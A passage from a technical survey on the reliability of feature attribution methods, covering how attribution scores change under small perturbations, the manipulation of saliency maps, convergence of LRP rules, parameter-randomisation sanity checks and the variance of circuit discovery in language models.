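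For vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, Jain and colleagues propose leaving out the missing patches altogether. A small vision transformer kept most of its original predictions even with large parts of the image missing. LIME then gives the same result for every baseline colour because no colour is used, so this consistency doesn't show that the scores are correct. A similar change to a larger transformer slightly increased the bias on brain scans in the medical tests. Outside vision, using the built-in support for missing values in XGBoost, a decision-tree method, raised the bias on a breast cancer dataset from 0.102 to 0.213.

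Training a network on masked images makes such images part of its training distribution. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out at random, its predictions became far more stable under masking. The retraining took about 20 hours on four GPUs. The new scores explain the retrained network, which may rely on different features from the one in use. A network trained on masked images also learns to infer missing features from the visible ones, so its scores move towards conditional Shapley values and may divide credit among correlated features.

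*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) observes that studies often leave the choice of baseline or perturbation implicit, although stating it takes little effort. For components, it lists the replacement value, the output measure and the distribution that supplies the replacements. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) makes the replacement rule part of how it evaluates a circuit, so a circuit that performs well with average activations may still fail with resampled ones. Reporting these choices doesn't correct a score, but it helps readers tell whether two studies disagree about the model or only made different comparisons.

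## Instability of attribution scores under small changes

Attribution scores are unstable if they change a lot under a small change that leaves the network's output about the same. Two analysts who use the same method, baseline and perturbation can still get different scores if one of them uses a photograph with slightly different pixel values, a network trained from another random seed, or a fresh sample of prompts. In *Robust Explainability*, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) treat stability as a requirement for every method, but add that the attribution map should change if a small perturbation alters the network's decision.

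The following function has a tiny ripple that never exceeds 0.0004:

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + \frac{\sin(1000\pi x_1)}{1000\pi}.$$

Its output is exactly 2 at both $(1, 1)$ and $(1.001, 0.999)$.

| Method (baseline of zero where needed) | Scores at $(1, 1)$ | Scores at $(1.001, 0.999)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Gradient × input | 2 and 1 | 0 and 0.999 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.001 | 1.007 and 1 | 0.993 and 1 |
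| Integrated Gradients | 1 and 1 | 1.001 and 0.999 |
| Occlusion | 1 and 1 | 1.001 and 0.999 |

The gradient is correct at both points, but each slope holds only over a tiny distance.

Sometimes the scores should change. Let $f(x) = x_3 x_1 + (1 - x_3)\,x_2$ with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. The output is 1 whether the switch $x_3$ is 0 or 1, but it comes from $x_2$ in the first case and from $x_1$ in the second. Rewording a prompt could flip a switch like this inside a language model. Exact interventions help to show whether a change in scores is warranted. Removing $x_1$ has almost the same effect at both points in the ripple function, but in the switch function its effect goes from 0 to 1.

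### Steering a map to a chosen picture

An attacker can search for unstable directions on purpose. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, chose a target map $h^t$ and adjusted an image $x$ by gradient descent to minimise

$$\|h(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x_{\text{adv}}) - g(x)\|^2,$$

where $h$ is the attribution map and $g$ the network's output. The first term brings the map closer to the target, and the second keeps the output nearly fixed. A ReLU's second derivative is zero, which gives the search no direction to follow. They therefore ran it on a copy of the network with smooth activation functions and tested the resulting image on the original.

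An attack that made barely visible changes to photographs altered the attribution maps produced by the plain gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and PatternAttribution. In one case the new map spelled out the words "this explanation was manipulated". The attack was tested on 100 photographs for each method. No photograph changed class, and the median change in the output was about 0.001. PatternAttribution had passed the constant-shift test by Kindermans and colleagues, so passing that test doesn't make a method stable in general.

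Averaging along a path makes Integrated Gradients stable in the ripple example, but not for every function. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero, moving the input from $(1.01, 1)$ to $(1, 1.01)$ changes the Integrated Gradients scores from 1.01 and 0 to 0 and 1.01, while the Shapley values change only from 0.51 and 0.50 to 0.50 and 0.51. Dombrowski and colleagues did not attack any perturbation methods.

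### Curvature and smoothing

One explanation is geometric. Inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. If a short step along the surface turns the gradient by a large angle, the surface must bend sharply. On a circle of radius 0.01, for example, a step of 0.016 along the circle turns the perpendicular by about 90 degrees.

Let $n(x)$ be the gradient divided by its length. For a network whose activation functions are softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1 + e^{\beta z})$, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

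$$\|n(x) - n(x_{\text{adv}})\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(x, x_{\text{adv}}) \le \beta\, C\; d(x, x_{\text{adv}}).$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the surface nearby, $d$ is the distance along the surface, and $C$ depends on the weights. The proof assumes that the gradient's length stays above some minimum. Low curvature therefore guarantees a stable gradient, but high curvature doesn't prove that an attack will succeed. Softplus approaches the ReLU as $\beta$ grows, so the bound becomes infinite for a ReLU network. The theorem covers only the gradient, and the evidence for propagation methods is experimental. (Curvature also causes the Taylor error discussed earlier, so a gradient that is unstable may also predict finite changes badly.)

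The remedy, β-smoothing, computes the map on a copy of the network in which softplus with $\beta$ around 1 replaces every ReLU, while the original network still makes the predictions. Lowering $\beta$ recovered the original maps from manipulated images for all six methods. SmoothGrad gave similar protection, but it typically needs 10 to 50 forward and backward passes, while β-smoothing needs one. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps were much less successful, though smoothing doesn't rule them out.

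Smoothing also makes the map less accurate, because it now describes a different function. At an input of zero, softplus with $\beta = 1$ outputs 0.69 instead of 0, and these differences can build up over many layers. Dombrowski and colleagues note that gradient maps look more like those of guided backpropagation and LRP when $\beta$ is small. Since guided backpropagation can be nearly independent of the model, some of the added stability may come from the maps depending less on the model.

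Another option is to train the network for low curvature. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) combined softplus activations with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and a penalty on the Hessian. They added random noise of 2.5 per cent of the pixel range to small photographs and measured the correlation between the maps with and without the noise.

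| Network | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Trained for low curvature | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

LRP looks very stable under random noise here, but the earlier attack could still manipulate its maps, so this stability doesn't guarantee robustness to an adversary. Strong versions of the penalties also reduced the network's accuracy. The new scores describe the retrained network rather than the one already in use, as with retraining on masked images.

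### Guarantees for removal-based scores

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, derived a bound for methods that remove features. For occlusion and Shapley values, with $d$ features,

$$\|s(x) - s(x')\| \le 2\sqrt{d}\; G\; \|x - x'\|.$$

The factor $G$ depends on what replaces the missing features. For a fixed baseline or values drawn from the marginal distribution, $G = L$, where $L$ is the most the output can change per unit of distance. For values drawn from the conditional distribution, $G = L + 2BM$, where $B$ is the largest possible size of the output and $M$ limits how fast the distribution of the missing features shifts as the observed ones change.

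In the simpler case, with the same replacements, each masked output changes by at most $L\|x - x'\|$. Each score is a weighted sum of masked outputs, and the absolute weights add up to 2, so no score changes by more than $2L\|x - x'\|$. Combining $d$ such changes into one distance multiplies the bound by $\sqrt{d}$.

For the ripple function, $L$ is about 2.24, so the bound allows the occlusion scores to change by at most 0.009 between the two points, while the gradient changes by 2. A similar guarantee for gradient methods would require the gradient to change slowly, but in a ReLU network it changes in jumps.

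The bound is loose for large inputs. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 features, so $2\sqrt{d}$ is about 776. Lin and colleagues call their bounds conservative and conclude that the stability of the scores depends largely on the stability of the model. In their experiments, weight decay made Shapley values more stable.

The extra term for conditional replacement reflects an instability that can actually occur. Suppose a model outputs $x_2$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability overall. The probability that $x_2 = 1$ is 0.1 when $x_1$ is below 0.5 and 0.9 when it is above. Moving from $(0.499, 1)$ to $(0.501, 1)$ leaves the output at 1, but the conditional Shapley value of $x_1$ changes from −0.2 to 0.2, although the model never uses $x_1$. The marginal Shapley values stay at 0 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$.

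Conditional replacement is more stable than the other replacements when the model changes instead of the input. If two models differ by at most $\delta$ on realistic inputs, their conditional scores differ by at most $2\sqrt{d}\,\delta$. With the other replacements, the scores are guaranteed to be close only if the models are also close on unrealistic inputs. Models built to deceive LIME and SHAP exploit this dependence on unrealistic inputs.

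### Training from another seed

In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) trained 30 copies of several image classifiers from different random starting weights. On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, the ResNet-18 copies had accuracies between 87.4 and 89.1 per cent. For each image, the researchers divided the size of the average attribution map by the size of its standard deviation across networks. A ratio below 1 means the variation between the networks' maps is larger than what the maps have in common.

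| Method, on ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Plain gradient | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| SmoothGrad, applied to Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 1.59 | 2.36 |

For a ratio of $r$, the maps of two networks typically have a cosine similarity of about $r^2/(1 + r^2)$, which is 0.26 for the gradient on Imagenette. Even 30 maps of pure noise would give a ratio of about 0.18, because their average isn't exactly zero, so the SHAP maps have little in common. Grad-CAM's high ratio may partly reflect how coarse its maps are, since a method that returned the same blob for every network would have an infinite ratio.

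Random starting weights are only part of the cause. In one comparison, giving every copy the same starting weights raised the gradient's ratio from 0.69 to 0.83, so the random order of the training data must matter too. In small test networks, the ratio rose with width, fell with depth, and dropped sharply when Woerl and colleagues added ReLUs or max-pooling.

Each network is a different function and may rely on different features of the same dog, so these differences don't show that any of the maps is wrong. The differences matter most to a scientist who uses a classifier to learn about the data, for example to find which tissue features predict a tumour's growth. Averaging the maps of 30 networks should raise the ratio by a factor of about 5.5, but it requires training all 30, and the average may not describe any single network.

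### Random sampling in LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP can give different scores when run twice on the same model and input. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) explains that each run of LIME draws new samples and fits a new linear model to them. Selecting only a few features makes the results less stable, because a slight change in the fit can replace one selected feature with another.

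For Shapley values estimated from $n$ random subsets, the standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of a feature's contribution across subsets. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, estimate how many samples per feature it takes to establish that one feature ranks above another:

$$n = \left(\frac{z}{s_i - s_j}\right)^2 (\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2),$$

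with $z = 1.96$ for a 5 per cent error rate. If both spreads are 0.5 and the scores differ by 0.02, this is about 4,800 samples. Halving the difference quadruples the number. On German credit data, their test could not confirm the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs. Their algorithms keep sampling until the top ranks pass the test or the budget runs out.

The background rows that SHAP uses to fill in missing features are a second source of randomness. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran Kernel SHAP five times per input, each time with a new sample of 100 background rows. For a tabular transformer on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the top feature differed in 42.9 per cent of pairs of runs. On two much smaller datasets, the usual top feature ranked first in about 96 to 97 per cent of runs. The distances between the lists of scores were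 small throughout. The top feature can change even when these distances are small if several features have nearly equal scores, but a lender who must give an applicant the main reason for a refusal needs the order to be right.

Explanations could be unstable even when the prediction was confident. Summarising the background rows by clustering made the results much more consistent across runs, but the top three features then often differed from those obtained with the full training data. Clustering changes the baseline distribution against which the scores measure each feature's contribution.

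### Circuits in language models

Circuit discovery also averages scores over prompts and keeps only the highest-ranked connections. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the variation at each stage. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of patching a connection had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. For the EAP estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The variation in the exact effect reflects real differences in how much a connection matters from prompt to prompt, and the increase in variation under EAP comes from the approximation.

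An average attribution score can be reliable even when scores vary widely between prompts. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 3 per cent of the mean. The cut-off is probably a larger problem, since a small error in a connection's score can move it from one side of the cut-off to the other.

Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

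| Change to the prompts | Average Jaccard index | Average share of prompts where circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same dataset with replacement | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New dataset from the same generator | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72 per cent of their connections. Resampling had the largest effect, which is odd because a new dataset of the same size should vary about as much. The rows may not be fully comparable, and the paraphrasing test left out one of the three tasks. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index under resampling exceeds 0.8.

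Changing the analyst's settings had even larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two circuits for the later-year task had 10 and 28 connections but shared only three, giving an index of 0.086. Both disagreed with the full model on about 20 per cent of prompts, so there was no reason to prefer either on performance. The index of 0.071 on the recipient task is weaker evidence, because those circuits had only six and nine connections and neither was a good account of the model, disagreeing with it on at least 69 per cent of prompts.

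A better estimator can remove some of this variation. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an activation, even if the activation changes only near the end of the path. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) introduces CEAP, which multiplies the gradient at each step by the activation's change in that step. Circuits found from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least about as much with CEAP as with EAP-IG, and often more, with similar faithfulness to the model.

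Some apparent instability comes from the measure of circuit quality. Wu and colleagues divide the circuit's change in output by the full model's and measure how far this ratio is from 1. If the model's output changes by 0.50 and the circuit's by 0.54, the result is 0.08. If the changes are 0.01 and 0.05, the gap is still 0.04, but the result is 4. They found that extreme values tend to occur on prompts where the full model's output changes little.

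If the model processes two phrasings differently, their attribution scores would still differ under better estimation. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. Random noise would not produce this pattern, but a linear estimate could if its systematic errors differed between templates. Exact patching across the two groups would be a stronger test.

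This does not necessarily contradict the index of 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. That figure comes from comparing circuits averaged over whole datasets, and the paraphrasing test left out the subject-verb agreement task. If the templates use different circuits, averaging over them can produce a stable circuit that does not describe any single template well.

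## Propagation rules and lost dependence on the model

Smoothing and path averaging use the network's own gradients but take them at different inputs. Propagation methods change the backward pass, replacing the derivative at some operations with a different multiplier. This could fix some of the gradient's faults with a single backward pass. On a ReLU network, the basic rule, LRP-ε, equals gradient × input, so any improvement has to come from other rules or other operations.

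### What a rule changes

Most propagation rules for transformers treat part of an operation as a constant during the backward pass. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) lists the main ones.

| Operation | What the rule does | Gradient fault it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| GELU or SiLU activation, $x\,\Phi(x)$ | Holds $\Phi(x)$ constant | Flat or misleading slopes |
| Layer normalisation | Holds the standard deviation constant | Scores that cancel because rescaling the vector has no effect |
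| Attention | Holds the attention weights constant | Counting the input through both the weights and the values |
| Product of two activations | Halves the gradient, as GIM does | Double counting |

GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, outputs $x\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. At $x = -0.75$ its output is −0.170 but its slope is only 0.0008, so gradient × input gives about −0.0006. A rule that holds $\Phi(x)$ fixed at 0.227 gives $-0.75 \times 0.227 = -0.170$, which is exact, but only for the comparison with an input of zero. If a patch changes $x$ from −0.75 to 1, the output rises by 1.01 and the rule gives 0.40, which is still closer than the gradient's 0.001.

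Normalising the vector $(3, 1)$, which has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, gives $(1, -1)$. The result stays the same for any change that keeps the first entry larger, so both gradients are zero. Holding the standard deviation constant gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first output. These scores sum to the output of 1, but they don't match the effects of removing each entry. Setting the first entry to zero lowers the output by 2, and setting the second to zero doesn't change it.

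The attention rule avoids the saturated softmax by sending all relevance through the values, so a component that only determines where a head attends gets no credit. A rule that linearises the softmax at its current input lets relevance reach the queries and keys, but it uses the ordinary derivative, which vanishes when one token has nearly all the weight. None of these rules helps with redundancy in a ReLU function such as $\min(1,\, x_1 + x_2)$, where the multiplier is still zero.

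### When only positive relevance passes back

Other rules depart further from the gradient to produce cleaner maps. The $z^+$-rule, also called LRP-α1β0, passes back only positive contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{[z_{ij}]^+}{\sum_k [z_{kj}]^+}\, R_j,$$

where $[z]^+$ is $z$ if positive and 0 otherwise. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, showed that this can make the map almost independent of the network's later layers.

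Each layer's rule is a matrix with no negative entries, and the map is the product of these matrices times the starting relevance. Multiplying by such a matrix replaces the columns with positive mixtures of one another, which draws them closer together. Sixt and colleagues prove that, if the matrices settle towards a limit with no zero column and no two orthogonal columns, the product approaches a matrix of rank one, $C = c\gamma^\top$. For any relevance vector $v$ arriving from the later layers,

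$$Cv = (\gamma^\top v)\,c,$$

so $v$ affects only the size and sign of the map. Normalising the map for display removes the size as well.

Suppose every layer has the matrix $\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$, and the two columns hold the maps for two classes. (Dividing by 3 would make each column sum to 1, as the rule requires, without changing the angles.)

| Layers | Product | Cosine between columns | First pixel's share, class A | First pixel's share, class B |
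|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$ | 0.80 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 2 | $\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$ | 0.976 | 55.6% | 44.4% |
| 3 | $\begin{pmatrix} 14 & 13 \\ 13 & 14 \end{pmatrix}$ | 0.997 | 51.9% | 48.1% |

After ten layers, the shares are 50.0008 and 49.9992 per cent. The classes rely on different pixels in every layer, but nobody could see this in the maps.

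Only matrices with negative entries can avoid this convergence, and some of those still converge. With −1 in place of 1, the cosines are −0.80, −0.976 and −0.997, so the two maps become identical except for their sign. By contrast, the columns of $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ stay at right angles however many times one multiplies the matrix by itself. Consistent with this, Sixt and colleagues found that LRP-αβ, which subtracts some negative relevance, still converged at its most common setting, α = 2 and β = 1.

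### Tests on image classifiers

Sixt and colleagues tested a six-layer classifier, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on 200 images each. They first compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The methods that converge scored close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In one example, the LRP-α1β0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly identical, although the photograph contained both animals.

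A second test sent two random relevance vectors back from a late layer and measured the cosine between them at each earlier layer. For nearly all the modified rules, the cosine reached at least 0.99. In the six-layer network, the median cosine for LRP-α1β0 was within a millionth of 1, so the problem doesn't require a very deep network. PatternAttribution, which had passed the constant-shift test, also converged, but the explanation for this rests partly on measurements of one set of trained patterns. Guided backpropagation fails for a different reason. Its extra ReLU makes the backward pass nonlinear.

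DeepLIFT did not converge. The tested version keeps positive and negative relevance apart, but each feeds into the other when it crosses a negative weight. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, leaving two separate chains, the method converged quickly. This is good evidence for their explanation, since the rest of the method stayed the same.

Using different propagation rules in different layers is common but helps only partly. With LRP-ε-style propagation in VGG-16's final dense layers and LRP-αβ in its convolutional layers, the maps responded to changes in the dense layers, but mostly through coarse changes in regional brightness, while the fine detail stayed the same. In ResNet-50, the mixture didn't solve the problem. Another proposal is to subtract the map for the other classes from the map for the chosen class. In the matrix example, this recovers the difference $(1, -1)$ from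 $(14, 13)$ and $(13, 14)$, but the difference is small compared with what the maps share, and Sixt and colleagues consider the underlying convergence unresolved.

Perturbation methods largely avoid the fault because they run the whole network forward on each altered input, so the later layers affect every score. Shapley values for a class also sum to the change in that class's logit, so two classes whose logits change by different amounts can't have identical scores, though the scores could be proportional. Some of a map's structure can still come from outside the model. LIME usually takes its image regions from the photograph alone, so its map would follow the outlines of objects even for a network with random weights.

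### The parameter randomisation test

Sixt and colleagues also used a test from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). The test compares a trained network's map with the map from a copy whose weights are random. The cascading version randomises the layers successively, from the top layer down to the input. If the maps stay the same, the method doesn't depend on what the model learned, so it can't help anyone debug the model.

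When layers of Inception v3 were randomised, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but those from guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM did not. Grad-CAM's result counts against Han and colleagues' claim that its scores can be independent of the model. For a network that estimates age from bone X-rays, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a network with entirely random weights. Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the guided maps identical when early layers were randomised. In their own implementation, the maps still did not change after they randomised the last layer, so the method does fail, but the original figures exaggerate the failure.

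A bird remained visible in the Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients maps after several blocks had random weights. The rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high, but that of the signed scores fell to zero almost immediately. Multiplying by the input explains both results. For example, three pixels with values $(10, 1, 0)$ might have gradients $(0.5, -0.4, 0.9)$ in the trained network and $(-0.6, 0.7, 0.2)$ in the random one. The scores are then $(5, -0.4, 0)$ and $(-6, 0.7, 0)$. Their absolute values rank the pixels identically, while the signed scores rank them in opposite orders. A map that shows only absolute values may therefore mostly reflect the input image.

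Results for propagation methods depend on the rule. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepLIFT was sensitive to randomisation, as were all the tested methods that leave the gradient unmodified. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), LRP maps still showed a bird after several blocks of a VGG network had been given random weights. A variant in which the classes compete for each pixel removed much of the bird. In Sixt and colleagues' version of the test, maps from the rules that converge kept an SSIM close to 1 after randomisation reached the convolutional layers.

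### Why the test can mislead

The randomisation test and occlusion tests give conflicting rankings of attribution methods. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) replaced the highest-scoring regions of photographs with blurred patches and recorded how fast the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, although guided backpropagation does worse than all three on the randomisation test.

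One reason is that noise does well on the randomisation test. SSIM contains the covariance between the two maps, and Binder and colleagues prove that, if this covariance is never negative, the expected score is lowest when it is zero. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh random numbers each time would therefore get a nearly perfect result. Gradients of deep ReLU networks are noisy, which helps them in the same way.

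The other reason is that a network with random upper layers still has much in common with the original. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no upper layers can make the output depend on it, and a correct map should leave that patch blank both before and after randomisation. Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of ResNet-34, the new logits were significantly correlated with the original ones, so correct maps for the two networks should also be similar.

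Large activations also tend to stay important under random weights. Suppose two groups have the same number of activations, but those in one group are at least ten times as large as those in the other. Binder and colleagues proved that, when the large activations' contribution to a neuron is positive, the probability that the small ones contribute more is at most about 3 per cent. This bound rises to 25 per cent if there are 100 times as many small activations as large ones.

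Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation has any effect on a map, but shouldn't be used to rank methods that pass it. This seems right, but it isn't a defence of the rules that converge, because the comparison between cat and spaniel used a trained network with no random weights. The occlusion results are also weaker evidence for those rules than they appear. Most ImageNet photographs show one kind of object, so a map that highlighted that object whatever class the analyst asked about would do well.

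*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposes two fixes. One averages over samples to reduce the noise. The other drops the similarity measure and checks whether the map becomes more complex after all the weights are randomized. A map of pure noise should fail this second version because it is equally complex before and after randomization.

Attribution methods can also be tested without random weights. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, arranged four photographs in a grid and gave each its own classification head, with no connection to the other three. When a method explains one head's output, any score it gives to the other three photographs must be wrong. In this and related grid tests, LRP could outperform every other method, but only with carefully chosen rules and parameters, and the results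 were sensitive to the network's architecture.

### Relevance patching in language models

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues brought propagation rules to the scoring of components. Their method, relevance patching (RelP), keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the derivative with a coefficient $\rho_c$ from LRP's backward pass:

$$s_c = (a_c^{\text{patch}} - a_c^{\text{original}}) \cdot \rho_c.$$

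RelP requires the same amount of computation as attribution patching. The experiments used the rules for activation functions and normalisation in every model, and the halving rule in the Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models, whose feed-forward networks multiply activations. They did not use the attention rule. Linear layers kept the signs of their contributions, so RelP in this form is not a positive-only chain, which would have to converge.

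The table gives each method's correlation with activation patching over 100 prompt pairs from the recipient task. The first number in each cell is for attribution patching and the second is for RelP. The residual stream is the vector that each layer adds to.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
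| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |

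RelP did better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception is attention outputs in GPT-2 small, where attribution patching was already accurate. The gains are largest for feed-forward networks and smallest, in most models, for attention. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, RelP's scores have correlations of 0.55 to 0.62 with the true effects, so a linear fit to them would account for only 30 to 39 per cent of the variance. Whether the model's size causes these low correlations is unclear, because only one large model was tested.

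Correlation is also unaffected by scale, so the table would look the same if RelP doubled every effect. These figures therefore can't be compared with the percentage errors that Zhang and Wang report. The correlations also don't show which rule produces the gain. The rule for activation functions may matter more than freezing normalisation, an obvious candidate, because attribution patching did not improve when Baroni and colleagues removed normalisation from GPT-2 altogether. That experiment couldn't rule normalisation out, though. Switching the rules off one at a time would help to settle this.

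In a second experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues searched Pythia-70M for circuits that make verbs agree with their subjects. The circuits were made of features from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite activations in terms of a small number of more readable features. RelP's circuits preserved the model's behaviour about as well as those from Integrated Gradients with ten steps, and RelP used less computation.

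### LRP on 60 language model failures

AttnLRP, an adaptation of LRP to transformers, scores both input tokens and internal states. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AttnLRP to investigate why language models made particular mistakes on benchmarks of instruction following, coding, mathematics and agent tasks. They explained the logit of the wrong token minus the logit of a better alternative.

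They compared AttnLRP with the plain gradient and CP-LRP on 60 failures. CP-LRP is an older variant that uses the rules that hold attention weights and normalisation constant. They masked the highest-scoring input tokens until the model no longer ranked the wrong token first.

| Method | Average number of tokens masked | Failures "fixed" |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
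| Plain gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

The fix rates differ by two failures out of 60, which could easily be chance. The number of masked tokens is more informative, since the gradient required about twice as many. But a failure counted as fixed whenever the model's first choice changed, even if the new answer was wrong. Masking can also push a prompt off-distribution, and without a random ranking for comparison, it's unclear how often masking any two tokens would have changed the first choice. The comparison also omits gradient × input, so some of the gap may come from multiplying by the input rather than from the propagation rules.

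In one failure, the model used a comma after the user had forbidden commas. Both LRP variants gave more weight to "not allowed" and "commas", whereas the gradient gave more weight to "Japan" and "Shakespearean", which described the text's subject and style. A developer would want this kind of result, but it is only one example, and a sensible-looking explanation may still be wrong. The two LRP variants performed almost equally despite treating attention differently. Edin and colleagues likewise found, in an ablation of GIM, that its softmax change added little to the ranking of input tokens.

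The failures were also unusually clear, because Tan and colleagues analysed only cases where they could find an alternative token that put the model back on a correct path. These cases made up 17 to 41 per cent of the failures, depending on the benchmark. Even after tracing relevance through the layers, the researchers could not explain many of the mathematical errors in this set.

Neither study tests directly for the fault that Sixt and colleagues found. RelP's correlations come from one task with one kind of output, and a method that gave nearly the same scores for every output could still match activation patching there. A direct test would keep the prompt fixed, change the pair of tokens whose logits the analyst compares, and check whether the scores change as the exact patching effects do. This test would matter most for rules that favour positive contributions, such as the γ-rule that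 Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list as an option for linear layers. Both studies also used models with at most 8 billion parameters and explained the choice of a single token with each score, so they don't show how well propagation rules work on much larger models or on errors that build up over many steps.

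## What attribution scores cannot reveal about a model

Better estimates and propagation rules bring a score closer to the quantity it is defined to measure. But even an exact score may not be enough to answer a user's question, such as whether raising a loan applicant's income would raise the chance of approval.

### Opposite slopes behind one score

For a model with a single feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, a complete method must give the feature a score of $f(1) - f(0)$, regardless of the values of $f$ at all other inputs.

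| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Slope at 1 | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| $3x$ up to 0.5, then $2 - x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.9 |
| $\min(2x, 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $4 - 4x$ up to 0.8, then $x$ | 4 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 1.1 |

The second function climbs to 1.5 at the midpoint and falls back to 1. It has the same score as the first, but a small increase in the feature lowers the output. The last function is identical to the first from 0.8 upwards but has a slope of −4 below that, which gives it a score of −3. If that slope were −0.25, the score would be zero. So raising a feature with a positive score can lower the output, and a feature with a score of zero can still affect it.

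Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this kind of example into a general theorem. It rests on four premises:

- **The method is complete and linear.** Linear here means that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, feature $j$ gets the score it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model. SHAP (with marginal replacement) and Integrated Gradients have both properties.
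- **The question is local.** The user wants to know how the output responds when feature $j$ moves by at most $\delta$ from its present value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside that range.
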